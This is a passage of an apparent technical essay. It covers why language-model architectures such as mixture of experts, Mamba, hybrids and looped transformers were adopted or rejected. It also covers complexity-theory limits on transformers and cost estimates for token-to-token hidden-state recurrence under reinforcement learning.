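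In tests by Narang and colleagues, a mixture-of-experts model called the Switch Transformer had five times the baseline's parameters and needed about 5% more operations. Its loss was 1.76, compared with 1.84 for the baseline, the best result of any design tested, but it trained about 9% more slowly. Later refinements added to the gain. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) compares a model that runs 2 of 32 experts with one that runs 8 of 128 smaller experts. Both have 17.8 billion parameters and use 2 billion per token, but using more, smaller experts raised the score on a mathematics test from 19.6 to 24.1.

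Routing keeps training parallel, since the choice of experts for a token depends only on that token's hidden state. The design started badly on the other three conditions. Experts sit on different chips, so each token's data has to travel to the right chip and back, and some chips sit idle while others are overloaded. Training can also go wrong, because if a router sends more tokens to a few experts early on, those experts get more training and the router then sends them even more tokens. Almost no software existed for splitting such models across chips. Google's GShard, a 2020 model with more than 600 billion parameters, came with its own system for doing this automatically.

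Companies worked for years on the problems with mixture-of-experts models because the gain was large. M2 balances its experts with adjustable biases that shift the router's scores. Kimi K3 runs only 16 of its 896 experts at a time, and Kimi (2026), Moonshot's announcement of the model, recommends running it on linked groups of at least 64 chips. This history suggests that companies will adopt a design before it has both good software and a good fit with the hardware.

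Hardware still limits which designs are adopted. According to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), designs with millions of tiny experts have not been adopted in industry because of the overhead of finding and loading the weights, and because small matrix multiplications use chips inefficiently.

### How a scan makes linear recurrence parallel

The main challengers to attention use simple linear recurrence, in which the state *h* changes at each step by a rule of this form:

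*h*ₜ = *a*ₜ × *h*ₜ₋₁ + *b*ₜ

The numbers *a*ₜ and *b*ₜ may depend on the current token but not on the previous state, so a chip can calculate all of them before calculating any of the states.

Suppose the state starts at 8 and the four steps are "halve and add 4", "halve and add 6", "halve and add 2" and "halve and add 8". Applied in order, they give 8, 10, 7 and 11.5. Any two steps in a row can be combined into one step of the same kind. The first two become "divide by 4 and add 8", and the last two become "divide by 4 and add 9". A chip can work out both of these at the same time, without the starting state, and then combine them into "divide by 16 and add 11", which turns 8 into 11.5.

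A step (*a*, *b*) followed by a step (*a*′, *b*′) equals the single step (*a*′*a*, *a*′*b* + *b*′). A parallel scan uses this rule to combine neighbouring pairs of steps, then pairs of pairs, and so on, before working back down to fill in the states in between. This takes about 20 rounds for a text of 1,024 tokens, compared with 1,024 steps in sequence.

This still doesn't work with squaring, because ten "square and add" steps produce a polynomial of degree 1,024, which two numbers can't describe. Combining linear steps also takes a lot of computation if the state is a long list of numbers and *a* is a full matrix, because the chip must multiply large matrices every time it combines two steps. Designers therefore keep *a* simple, for example by using a separate factor for each number in the state, but this also restricts what a layer can compute.

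### S4, Mamba and Mamba-2

Albert Gu, Karan Goel and Christopher Ré of Stanford University introduced S4, a state-space model, in 2021. State-space models take their equations from control engineering. S4 uses the same factors for every token, so a token's effect on later states depends only on its distance from them. This makes the whole layer one long convolution, which the fast Fourier transform, a standard algorithm, computes quickly. S4 was the first model to solve Path-X, a test that requires following a path through an image presented as a sequence of 16,384 pixels.

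Fixed factors suit signals such as audio better than language. A language model needs to keep a name and discard filler words, but S4 applies the same factors to both. In 2023 Gu and Tri Dao introduced Mamba, whose factors depend on the current token. This change rules out the convolution, so Mamba uses a parallel scan instead, and its code keeps the states in the GPU's small, fast on-chip memory. In tests at sizes up to about 3 billion parameters, Mamba matched transformers twice its size.

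Mamba's scan left most of a modern GPU's computing capacity unused, because the scan consists of ordinary multiplications and additions, while most of that capacity is in units that only multiply matrices. Nvidia's A100 can perform 312 trillion operations per second in those units at 16-bit precision, but only 19.5 trillion of ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

Dao and Gu redesigned the layer in 2024 to fix this. Mamba-2 works with the same three lists of numbers that attention computes for each token. The key *k* identifies what the token offers, the value *v* holds the content to pass on, and the query *q* determines what the token retrieves from earlier ones. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) gives the update for layers of this type, in which the state *S* is a grid of numbers:

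*S*ₜ = *γ*ₜ *S*ₜ₋₁ + *v*ₜ*k*ₜᵀ

The layer reads the state by multiplying it by the query. Written out in full, the output at position *t* is a sum over every position *s* up to *t*:

output = sum of (*γ*ₛ₊₁ × … × *γ*ₜ) × (*q*ₜ · *k*ₛ) × *v*ₛ

The products *q* · *k* are the scores that attention uses, and a GPU can compute all of them in one matrix multiplication. It then only has to multiply each score by a decay factor. Mamba-2 can apply the decay separately because it has a single factor *γ* for the whole state. In the original Mamba, each number in the state decays at its own rate, so the decay can't be separated from the product.

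Attention's computation grows faster than the length of the text, so Mamba-2 uses this method only within blocks of text and passes the state from one block to the next. A text of 8,192 tokens has only 32 blocks of 256 tokens. Dao and Gu measured Mamba-2's method at two to eight times the speed of Mamba's scan. The model gave up some flexibility, but the extra speed let them enlarge its state from 16 numbers per channel to between 64 and 256, so it could hold more information from earlier text. Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg, writing on Computer Architecture Today, use the term "MatMul-reduction" for recasting problems as matrix multiplications in this way.

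Mamba-2 trained in parallel, suited the chips and came with public code, but it did not replace attention. Researchers at Nvidia trained 8-billion-parameter models on up to 3.5 trillion tokens in 2024 to find out why. Pure Mamba and Mamba-2 models matched the transformer on many tasks but did worse on tasks that required copying from the text or learning from examples in it. Like the LSTM, these models must compress a long text into a state of fixed size. A hybrid in which only 7% of the layers were attention beat the transformer on all 12 standard tasks, by 2.65 points on average.

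### How FlashAttention helped the incumbent

While these rivals developed, attention became much faster without changing its results. For a text of 8,192 tokens, one attention head produces 67 million scores, or 134 MB at 16 bits each. An A100 has only about 20 MB of fast on-chip memory, so standard code wrote the scores to the slower main memory, read them back to apply softmax, wrote the results and read them again. The chip spent much of its time waiting for these transfers.

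Dao and colleagues released FlashAttention in 2022 to remove this traffic. The code loads a small tile of keys and values, computes the scores for that tile and adds the tile's contribution to a running result. Softmax needs the total over all positions, so the code also keeps a running total and the largest score so far, and rescales the earlier contributions when a larger score appears. The final result is exact, and the full grid of scores never reaches main memory. GPT-2 trained up to three times as fast as with a widely used earlier implementation, and attention's memory use grew only in proportion to the length of the text.

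FlashAttention weakened the case for many approximations of attention. These used fewer operations but often ran no faster in practice, and now they had to compete with a faster implementation of exact attention. Later versions adapted the code to newer Nvidia chips. Dao worked on both FlashAttention and Mamba and used similar memory techniques in each, so the same expertise also helped an alternative to the transformer.

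### MiniMax's return to full attention

In January 2025 MiniMax released MiniMax-Text-01, a 456-billion-parameter model with seven linear layers for every layer of full attention. The linear layers used Lightning Attention, which follows the Mamba-2 rule but with a fixed *γ* for each head. In October 2025 the company went back to full attention in every layer of its M2 model. Haohai Sun, the head of M2's pretraining, explained why in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*

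The most important was quality. The hybrids looked as good as full attention on the benchmarks of the time, but at larger scale they were clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, which combines several separate facts. MiniMax devised new tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention, but Sun did not trust those tests to predict performance at still larger scales. Testing hard reasoning reliably also takes a lot of compute, which efficient attention is supposed to save.

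Sun's other reasons concerned software and numerical precision. In theory, linear attention takes less compute than full attention beyond a few thousand tokens, but the speed of many linear designs is limited by moving data, even in training. They are also more sensitive to low-precision numbers. MiniMax had already run into serious precision problems during reinforcement learning on an earlier model, M1.

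Two methods for serving models cheaply also assume that the model uses attention. Prefix caching saves the keys and values for the opening of a conversation so the model doesn't have to process it again. The software can cut this record at any token, but a recurrent state blends all earlier tokens together, so the software has to save separate copies of the state at chosen points. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them all in one pass. If the large model rejects the third token, the software can drop that token's entry from the attention cache, but it has to restore a recurrent layer to an earlier state.

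MiniMax published no figures for the deficits of its linear layers, but it did publish some for another kind of hybrid, in which some layers attend only to a recent window of tokens.

| Test | Full attention | Sliding-window hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| Finding common words in 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Finding common words in 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
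| Translation learned from reference material in the prompt | 60.0 | 45.0 |

The weakness appeared only in tests that depend on long texts, so a company that checked only general knowledge and mathematics would have missed it. The results were less uniform after further training, with the hybrid doing much worse than full attention on a telecoms customer-service test but better on a retail one.

These results may reflect the effects of converting a model more than the design itself. MiniMax took models already trained with full attention and continued training them with windows. Sun found that the patterns for retrieving distant information form early in pretraining and that later training can hardly change them. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes sliding-window hybrids that match or beat full attention. Xiaomi credits a learned term that lets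 a layer give little or no attention to any token, although Sun says MiniMax's problem had a different cause.

### Hybrids at full scale

Scholak (2025), whose team was working on hybrids, describes in *Trouble in LA LA Land* the dismay that MiniMax's post of 25 October 2025 caused. Within days, Moonshot published contrary evidence in its technical report, *Kimi Linear*, which describes a hybrid that outperformed full attention in matched comparisons on short texts, long texts and reinforcement learning.

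Moonshot's Kimi Linear builds on Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent layer that Alibaba had used in Qwen3-Next. A DeltaNet layer removes what its state already holds under a key before writing the new value, so old and new content interfere less. Moonshot's version, Kimi Delta Attention, also lets different parts of the state fade at different rates. Mamba-2 had dropped this feature for speed, and Moonshot restored it with a purpose-built block algorithm. Kimi Linear and Qwen3-Next both use three recurrent layers for every attention layer. *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026) notes that this ratio worked best in Moonshot's tests at a fixed compute budget, and that equal numbers of each did nearly as well.

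Kimi K3 scaled the design from 48 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, with 69 recurrent layers and 24 attention layers. Its attention layers store 27 KiB for each token of context. If all 93 layers were attention layers of the same type, they would store about 105 KiB per token, so a million-token text would need roughly 105 GiB of memory instead of 27. Moonshot reports that K3 turns compute into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, K2. That figure covers all the changes to architecture, data and training, so it doesn't show how much the recurrent layers contributed.

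K3 also shows how quickly a company can remove a software obstacle. Nine months after MiniMax named prefix caching as a problem, Moonshot wrote the missing code for its recurrent layers and contributed it to vLLM, a widely used program for running models. The commercial purpose was obvious, because Moonshot charges $3.00 per million tokens for new input and $0.30 for cached input, and more than 90% of the input in coding work comes from the cache. Late in K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the work optimising the team's GPU code. If AI systems can write such code cheaply, missing software will hold back new architectures less than it did in 2017.

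By late 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis's Japanese-language comparison *オープンウェイトモデルの比較* ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro and Tencent Hy4 as the most capable open-weight models. The table shows the layers of these and other prominent models, based on Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*. All except the Qwen model use a mixture of experts.

| Model | Parameters: total / used per token | Layers that connect positions |
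|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion / 104 billion | 69 recurrent (Kimi Delta Attention), 24 sparse attention |
| Tencent Hy4 | 770 billion / 49 billion | 78 sparse attention |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion / 49 billion | 61 compressed attention |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (Nvidia) | 550 billion / 55 billion | 48 recurrent (Mamba-2), 12 full attention |
| MiniMax M3 | 428 billion / 23 billion | 57 sparse attention, 3 full attention |
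| GLM-5.3-Flash (Z.ai) | 320 billion / 18 billion | 34 recurrent (Kimi Delta Attention), 11 sparse attention |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion / 27 billion | 48 recurrent (Gated DeltaNet), 16 full attention |

Sparse attention keeps the record of every earlier token but reads only part of it. In K3.1 Pro, a small indexer selects up to 2,048 positions for each query. Developers can add sparse attention to a finished model, as Moonshot did when it converted K3's 24 attention layers during the further training that produced K3.1 Pro. MiniMax moved away from full attention again in M3, this time to sparse attention.

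Recurrent layers remain a minority choice. Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* covers 101 entries in the gallery up to late August 2026. Fifteen combined attention with linear-attention layers, and seven used Mamba or similar layers. Only xLSTM 7B had no attention. The count has no category for models that pass a top-layer hidden state to the next token.

Looping has also returned, with far fewer passes than the 16 that failed in 2021. GLM-5.4, a model of about 750 billion parameters from November 2026, runs 28 of its 78 layers twice. The much smaller Inkling 2 Mini runs 12 of its 24 layers three times.

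### Scoring the cases

The table compares the LSTM and the main cases from 2012 onwards. The scores are rough judgements. "Retrofitting" means converting a model already trained with another design.

| Case | Parallel training | Fit with chips | Stability at scale | Software at first | Quality gain | Retrofitting | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks on GPUs | Yes | Good | Good | New, soon public | Large | No | Adopted |
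| LSTM | No | Poor | Good for its time | Basic | Large over earlier recurrent networks | No | Adopted, then replaced |
| Transformer | Yes | Good | Good | New, soon public | Large | No | Adopted |
| Mixture of experts | Yes | Mixed | Difficult at first | Poor | Large | Possible | Standard in large open models |
| Mamba or Mamba-2 alone | Yes | Poor, then good | Good up to 8 billion parameters | Limited | Mixed, with weak recall | Hard | Rare |
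| Hybrids with recurrent layers | Yes | Good | Precision problems | Poor | Disputed, with large memory savings | Hard | Growing minority |
| Sliding-window hybrids | Yes | Good | Good | Good | None or negative, but cheaper | Failed at MiniMax | Common |
| Sparse attention | Yes | Mixed | Good | Limited | Little, but cheaper | Easy | Common in the largest models |
| Looped models | Yes | Good | Hard to tune in 2021 | Good | Negative in 2021 | Uncertain | A few since 2026 |

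Whether a design allows parallel training separates the cases best. The LSTM, which led the field for years, is the only design in the table that doesn't, and it was replaced once a design that did also gave better results.

The remaining factors explain less. Mixture of experts scored poorly on software and stability but spread because the gain was large. Mamba-2 scored well on most factors but was rarely used on its own because its recall was weak. Looped models had suitable chips and software in both 2021 and 2026, so chips and software can't explain why developers first rejected them and later adopted them.

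Nine cases are too few to separate factors that tend to occur together, and most of the later designs are variations on the transformer. Hindsight also affects the scores. A successful design attracts programmers who improve its software and researchers who learn to keep it stable, so mature software can be a result of winning as much as a cause.

The record also leaves out most failures. MiniMax was unusual in explaining publicly why it abandoned a design. Companies with closed models rarely describe their architectures, let alone the ones they rejected. Some may have trained large models with token-to-token recurrence and given up, or never tried because they expected the training to be too slow. The published record would look the same in either case, so the absence of such models is only weak evidence about how well they would perform.

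## Theory: what parallel training gives up

A transformer trains fast because each layer processes every position at once. For the same reason, it can perform only a fixed number of dependent steps before it writes a token. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that a transformer that must answer immediately can solve only problems that have an extremely parallel solution. They also speculated that any architecture as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits.

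### Tracking a sequence of swaps

Five balls, numbered 1 to 5, start in the positions with the same numbers. Someone swaps the balls in positions 1 and 3, then those in 3 and 5, then those in 4 and 2. Ball 5 ends up in position 3. If the first two swaps happen in the opposite order, it ends up in position 1, so a model has to take the order into account.

*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) uses this task to represent state tracking in general. A model faces the same kind of problem when it follows the pieces in a chess game or the variables in a program. A light switch is much easier to track, because its final position depends only on whether the number of flips is odd, and a model can count the flips in any order.

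Merrill and Sabharwal made the difference precise by comparing transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. A circuit's depth is the longest chain of gates in it. Some of the gates can count, for example by outputting 1 if at least *k* of their inputs are 1. They showed that circuits of fixed depth can reproduce any transformer with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, and that the number of gates grows only as a power of the input's length. The problems that such circuits can solve form a class called TC⁰.

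The light switch problem is in TC⁰, but the five-ball problem almost certainly isn't. If a fixed-depth circuit could solve the five-ball problem, TC⁰ would equal NC¹, a class that contains TC⁰. Complexity theorists generally believe the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it. Most of the limits in this field depend on similar conjectures.

The proof also assumes that the transformer's numerical precision grows only logarithmically with input length. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰.

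### What written steps and loops add

A model allowed to write out intermediate steps can record the arrangement after each swap, so each forward pass has to apply only one swap. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that about *n* written steps are enough for any task of this kind with *n* inputs and a fixed number of possible states. If the number of steps can grow as any power of *n*, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, a class called P.

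*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) shows that longer chains keep making more problems solvable. For any reasonable number of steps *r* that is at least *n*, some problems need more than *r* steps but no more than *r*^1.01, and the same holds for any other exponent above 1. The result doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture, and it builds on a 1965 theorem that computers with more time can solve more problems.

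Looping some of its layers lets a transformer track the five balls in fewer steps. Two swaps in a row are equivalent to one rearrangement, so the model can combine neighbouring pairs, then pairs of pairs, as a parallel scan does. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) designed a transformer that does this by looping eight layers and then running nine more. Each extra loop doubles the number of swaps it can handle, so 1,024 swaps take ten loops, compared with 1,024 steps for a chain of thought that records every arrangement.

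The same doubling can test whether a path connects two points in a network. The first loop finds all paths of up to two links, the next finds those of up to four, and so on, so seven loops are enough for a network of 128 points. But for *n* points, this construction also uses *n*³ blank tokens as working space. That is about 2.1 million tokens for 128 points, which makes the construction more a proof of principle than a practical method.

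Looping limits what a model can compute in a way that chain of thought does not. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) show in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* that models with enough blank tokens, and a number of loops that grows as a power of log *n*, can solve exactly the problems in NC, the class of problems with efficient parallel solutions. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) adds that models with the same number of loops are somewhat less powerful if numerical precision stays fixed, as it does on real chips.

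| Extra computation for an input of length *n* | What a transformer can then solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* written steps | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About *n* written steps | Also the five balls and similar tracking tasks |
| Written steps growing as a power of *n* | Exactly the problems in P |
| About log *n* loops | Also the five balls and, with blank tokens, paths through networks |
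| Loops growing as a power of log *n*, with blank tokens | Exactly the problems in NC |

The gains from looping depend on the number of loops growing with the input. A model that always loops four times is, in theory, a deeper transformer of fixed depth, so it stays in TC⁰. The same applies to GLM-5.4, which always runs 28 of its layers twice. The second pass may let it handle longer problems, but it does not move the model into a higher complexity class.

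### Why Mamba shares the limit

Merrill and colleagues proved that Mamba and S4 are also in TC⁰, even though Mamba carries a state from token to token. Each swap of the balls can be represented as a matrix, and the product of these matrices depends on their order. Mamba instead multiplies each number in its state by a separate factor. The order doesn't matter when multiplying ordinary numbers, and a fixed-depth circuit can compute the whole product at once. This makes Mamba easy to train in parallel but also limits what it can compute.

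Their experimental results matched the proof. A traditional recurrent network learned to track rearrangements of five objects with a single layer, but transformers, S4 and Mamba did not learn this with a fixed number of layers. When the researchers modified a linear layer so that each token could supply a full matrix, one layer was enough.

DeltaNet, the family behind the recurrent layers in Kimi K3 and recent Qwen models, lies between these extremes. Its updates mix the numbers in the state, so the order of the updates can matter. *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (Merrill, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares how deep a circuit must be to reproduce each design when every gate has only a few inputs. For a text of *n* tokens, a transformer needs a depth proportional to log *n*, which is 16 to 20 for texts of 64,000 to a million tokens. DeltaNet needs about three times that depth.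 A traditional recurrent network probably needs a depth proportional to the square of log *n*, which is 256 to 400 for the same texts.

Designers can therefore gain some ability to track order by giving up a little parallelism, so the trade-off is less strict than the 2022 suggestion implied. But at fixed precision, DeltaNet cannot track even whether a light switch is on or off unless one of its coefficients is allowed to exceed 1. *Non-Commutative State Tracking with Input-Dependent Low-Rank Updates in Mamba-3* (2026) describes a similar modification for the newest version of Mamba.

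### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Tracking the five balls is too hard for a fixed-depth model but only mildly serial, since a few more rounds handle far more swaps. Other problems seem to have no such shortcut. Rule 110 is a simple system in which each cell in a row is on or off, and its value in the next row depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Finding a cell's value in the thousandth row apparently requires computing nearly all the rows before it.

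*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) calls a problem inherently serial if no circuit of reasonable size can solve it with a depth that grows only as a power of log *n*, where *n* is the input size. The paper hypothesizes that many important tasks are inherently serial, including mathematical reasoning, physical simulation and planning. Progress on such tasks would require more sequential steps, not just more parallel computation.

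This depends on two assumptions. One is that some problems in P have no efficient parallel solution, which most complexity theorists believe. The other is that the tasks people care about resemble the hardest cases, which is much less certain. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a parallel method may solve most cases that occur in practice, or come close enough to be useful. They class mathematical questions as serial because the steps of a solution can depend on each other like the gates in a circuit. But a school problem with eight dependent steps might fit inside one forward pass of a large model.

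They also cite experiments by Aggarwal and Welleck on four mathematics benchmarks. One long chain of thought scored higher than a majority vote among several shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens. This fits the hypothesis, but a longer chain also gives a model more chances to notice and correct its mistakes, so serial depth may not be the whole explanation.

Even if the hypothesis is right, it isn't a reason to prefer hidden reasoning to text, because a chain of thought also supplies serial steps. Some repetitive processes don't supply them. Diffusion models refine an output over many passes, but Liu and colleagues proved that if the repeated network is in TC⁰, the whole process is normally in TC⁰ too.

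### From theorems to trained models

The theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, and real inputs may never be long enough for this to matter. If each layer can have its own weights, Merrill and Sabharwal's method tracks the balls through *n* swaps in 4 × log₂ *n* + 5 layers, with the logarithm rounded up. By that formula, a 94-layer transformer has enough layers for about 4 million swaps.

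Training may not find the right weights even when a transformer has enough layers, according to researchers interviewed for Quanta Magazine's *How Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Helps Neural Networks Compute*. Merrill and Sabharwal tested this by training transformers on 100 million sequences of rearrangements, and the results roughly matched the theory. Each doubling of the sequence length required about five more layers, while doubling the network's width allowed only about seven more rearrangements. But this was a single task with plentiful training data, whereas a language model has to learn such skills from ordinary text.

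The theorems also don't predict which architecture will perform best overall. In theory, a traditional recurrent network can solve problems that a transformer can't solve in one pass, yet transformers learn language with far less computation than LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network. The proofs assume ideal weights and leave out how much data and computation it takes to find them.

Nor do they show that people can read the reasoning, because written tokens serve only as memory in the proofs about chain of thought.

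### Counting the steps in training

Suppose a 94-layer model trains on a text of 8,192 tokens. The table shows how many layer computations must run one after another during the forward pass. Error signals then travel back through the same number of steps.

| Design | Dependent layer steps | Positions per step | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 94 | 8,192 | 1× |
| All layers looped four times | 94 × 4 = 376 | 8,192 | 4× |
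| Top state feeds the next token | 94 × 8,192 = 770,048 | 1 | About 1× |

Looping four times quadruples both the arithmetic and the number of sequential steps, so each step still has enough work to keep the chips busy. Feeding the top state to the next token adds hardly any arithmetic but splits the work into 8,192 times as many sequential steps. Looping therefore slows training less, even though it takes more arithmetic. Controlled experiments are needed to determine whether its benefits justify the extra computation.

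Training many texts together helps only partly. A batch of 4 million tokens holds about 500 texts of this length, so with token-to-token recurrence each step would process about 500 positions, one from each text. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on around 16,000 GPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*. With that many GPUs, there would be more than 30 for each position.

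### The latency limit

Every dependent step takes some minimum time, because chips need a few microseconds to exchange results however little they send. Epoch AI used this to estimate the largest model that anyone could train within a fixed period, regardless of how many chips they had:

*N* ≤ (*t* × *B*) / (80 × layers × latency)

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *t* is the training time and *B* is the batch size, the number of tokens processed before each weight update. The 80 assumes 20 training tokens per parameter, two matrix multiplications per layer, and a forward and a backward pass. With a latency of 9 microseconds, 120 layers, batches of 4 million tokens and three months of training, the limit is about 400 trillion parameters. Training a model of that size would take 2 × 10³¹ operations. When Epoch AI made the estimate, the largest known model had used about 5 × 10²⁵ operations,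 so latency was no obstacle for ordinary transformers.

The same formula gives very different limits for the two kinds of recurrence. Four loops multiply the number of layers by four, which lowers the limit to 100 trillion parameters and about 10³⁰ operations. Token-to-token recurrence over 8,192 tokens lowers it to about 49 billion parameters and 3 × 10²³ operations, less than a hundredth of what the largest known model had already used.

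That last figure is rough. Epoch AI's latency estimate assumes that chips communicate after every matrix multiplication, and a smaller model spread over fewer chips could avoid some of that communication. A tenfold cut in latency would raise the limit on operations a hundredfold, to 3 × 10²⁵, which is still below the number used to train the largest known model of that time. The calculation also assumes that training follows the recurrence exactly through the whole text, and it covers only pretraining, not reinforcement learning.

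A laboratory could try to escape the limit with larger batches, which mean fewer updates. This works up to the critical batch size, beyond which extra tokens bring diminishing returns. Each batch gives a noisy estimate of how to change the weights, and once the estimate is good enough, more data hardly improves it. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024), by Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph, presents a simple model of this, first proposed by McCandlish and colleagues:

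progress per update = maximum progress / (1 + critical batch size / batch size)

At the critical batch size, each update makes half the maximum possible progress. Doubling the batch raises this to two-thirds, so each update uses twice the computation for a third more progress.

*How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (Zhang, Morwani and colleagues, 2025) measured how the critical batch size changes with the scale of training. Epoch AI gives the result as 17.75 × *D*^0.47, where *D* is the number of training tokens. That is about 8 million tokens for a run of 1 trillion tokens and 23 million for a run of 10 trillion. Ten times as much data therefore requires more than three times as many updates.

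The exact limit on batch size seems to depend on the training method. For a run of 10.4 billion tokens, the formula gives a critical batch size of about 0.9 million tokens, but *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports almost no loss of quality at 2 million with a different method. To cancel out the extra steps of token-to-token recurrence, however, a batch of 4 million tokens would have to grow 8,192-fold, to about 33 billion, which is far beyond what any plausible improvement in training methods would allow.

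### How narrow the text channel is

Despite these drawbacks, token-to-token recurrence can carry much more information from one forward pass to the next. The forecast scenario *AI 2027*, quoted in *An idea for avoiding neuralese architectures*, puts the capacity of a token at 16.6 bits (log₂ of a vocabulary of 100,000), while a hidden state of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers can hold 65,536 bits, almost 4,000 times as much. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* points out that an ordinary transformer loses information twice, first when it turns the hidden state into probabilities for the next token and again when the program samples a token.

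The ratio overstates how much a model would gain, because the next step rarely needs everything in the hidden state. Five balls have 120 possible arrangements, so the arrangement after each swap fits into 7 bits, which a single token can hold. A model can write several tokens when one is too few, and it can still use attention to reach most of what it computed at earlier positions.

Models also don't fill the space they have. Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, found that the hidden states of language models typically hold little information about their input, however much data and computation went into training. When Badger trained networks specifically to reproduce their input, they stored it almost perfectly. This suggests that models use their capacity to store input only if training rewards it.

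A wide channel would help most with large intermediate results. If each step of a problem rearranged 1,000 objects, recording the result of one step would take about 8,500 bits, or at least 514 tokens, while a single hidden state could in principle hold all of it. But learning to use a hidden state this way would normally require the slow, serial training that the transformer was designed to avoid.

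## Cost estimates: whether reinforcement learning removes the penalty on recurrence

Oliver Sourbut, who has a background in reinforcement learning, argued in 2026 that the growth of reinforcement learning weakens the main reason for avoiding token-to-token recurrence. Training on every position at once is a huge advantage when nearly all training is pretraining, but it matters less as reinforcement learning takes a larger share. A model that must generate its tokens one at a time anyway might as well pass on its full hidden state. Sourbut also suggested that developers might use recurrence only in the reinforcement learning stage, but he described the argument as partly speculative and had not done the calculations.

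The scenario *AI 2027* made a similar case in 2025. It described recurrence as inefficient in pretraining and in supervised training on fixed texts, and forecast a much better trade-off by April 2027, partly because post-training (everything after pretraining) would make up a larger share of total training. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* goes further, arguing that recurrent models face no similar disadvantage in post-training because the training signal there usually comes once per attempt rather than once per token. This is roughly true when the model generates attempts, but recurrent models still face the disadvantage when learning from them.

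### Generation and updates

Each round of reinforcement learning has two main stages: generation, in which the model writes its attempts, and the update, in which the training program adjusts the weights.

The attempts are already complete when the update starts, so a transformer can process all their positions in parallel, as in pretraining. Although each attempt gets a single score, the program applies it to every token the model wrote, so it needs each token's probability and has to send error signals back from all of them. With token-to-token recurrence, it would have to go through each attempt again one token at a time, then back in reverse.

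In two training runs timed in *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026), generation took 100 and 134 seconds per round, while the update took about 31. The update was faster even though it needs roughly three times as much arithmetic per token, because it runs backwards as well as forwards. Generation is slow because the chip has to keep reloading the model's weights and stored context from memory (*SortedRL*, 2026). An update processes tokens in parallel, so it can load the weights once and apply them to thousands of tokens.

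A serial update would lose that benefit. If replaying the attempts takes as long as writing them did, and the backward pass takes twice as long as the replay, the update in those two runs would take 300 to 400 seconds, or 10 to 13 times as long as it does now.

A transformer can also do part of its generation in parallel. Speculative decoding, where the large model checks several drafted tokens in one parallel pass, cut generation time in the two runs from 134 to 87 seconds and from 100 to 57 seconds. A model with token-to-token recurrence could not check drafted tokens in parallel, because checking each token requires the hidden state from the previous one. It would also have to read files and search results one token at a time, unless its designers switched off the recurrence for text the model did not write.

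### A simple cost model

Let *P*, *G* and *U* be the shares of chip time that an ordinary transformer spends on pretraining, generation and updates, and let *s* be the factor by which recurrence slows a parallel pass. The total cost, relative to the transformer, is

cost = *s* × (*P* + *U*) + *G*

Suppose *s* is 10, which matches the method of Wang and colleagues with ten parallel passes. That setup would train the model to carry information across nine tokens. The value is only an illustration, and exact recurrence over a long text could be far slower.

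If recurrence makes pretraining and updates take 10 times as much chip time and leaves generation unchanged, a laboratory that uses 50% of its chip time for pretraining, 40% for generation and 10% for updates would need 10 × 0.6 + 0.4 = 6.4 times as much in total. A laboratory that uses 99% for pretraining would need about 9.9 times as much. Moving half of all training into reinforcement learning therefore cuts the multiple by about a third. For recurrence to only double the total, generation would have to take up 89% of the original chip time.

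Adding recurrence only after pretraining changes the result much more, because pretraining then costs the same as before. The table assumes that generation takes 80% of reinforcement learning time, so the total for the laboratory with the even split is 0.5 + 0.4 + 10 × 0.1 = 1.9 times the original cost.

| Pretraining | Generation | Updates | Cost with recurrence throughout | Cost with recurrence after pretraining |
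|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 9.9× | 1.02× |
| 91% | 7.3% | 1.8% | 9.3× | 1.16× |
| 50% | 40% | 10% | 6.4× | 1.9× |
| 15% | 68% | 17% | 3.9× | 2.5× |

The last two columns show that more reinforcement learning reduces the penalty for using recurrence throughout training but increases the penalty for adding it late, because there are more updates to slow down. The penalty for adding it late was therefore already low enough to accept when reinforcement learning was a tiny part of training. A larger share gives a model more training in which it could learn to use its hidden states. All of this assumes that a model pretrained without recurrence can learn to use it afterwards.

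### How much of training is reinforcement learning

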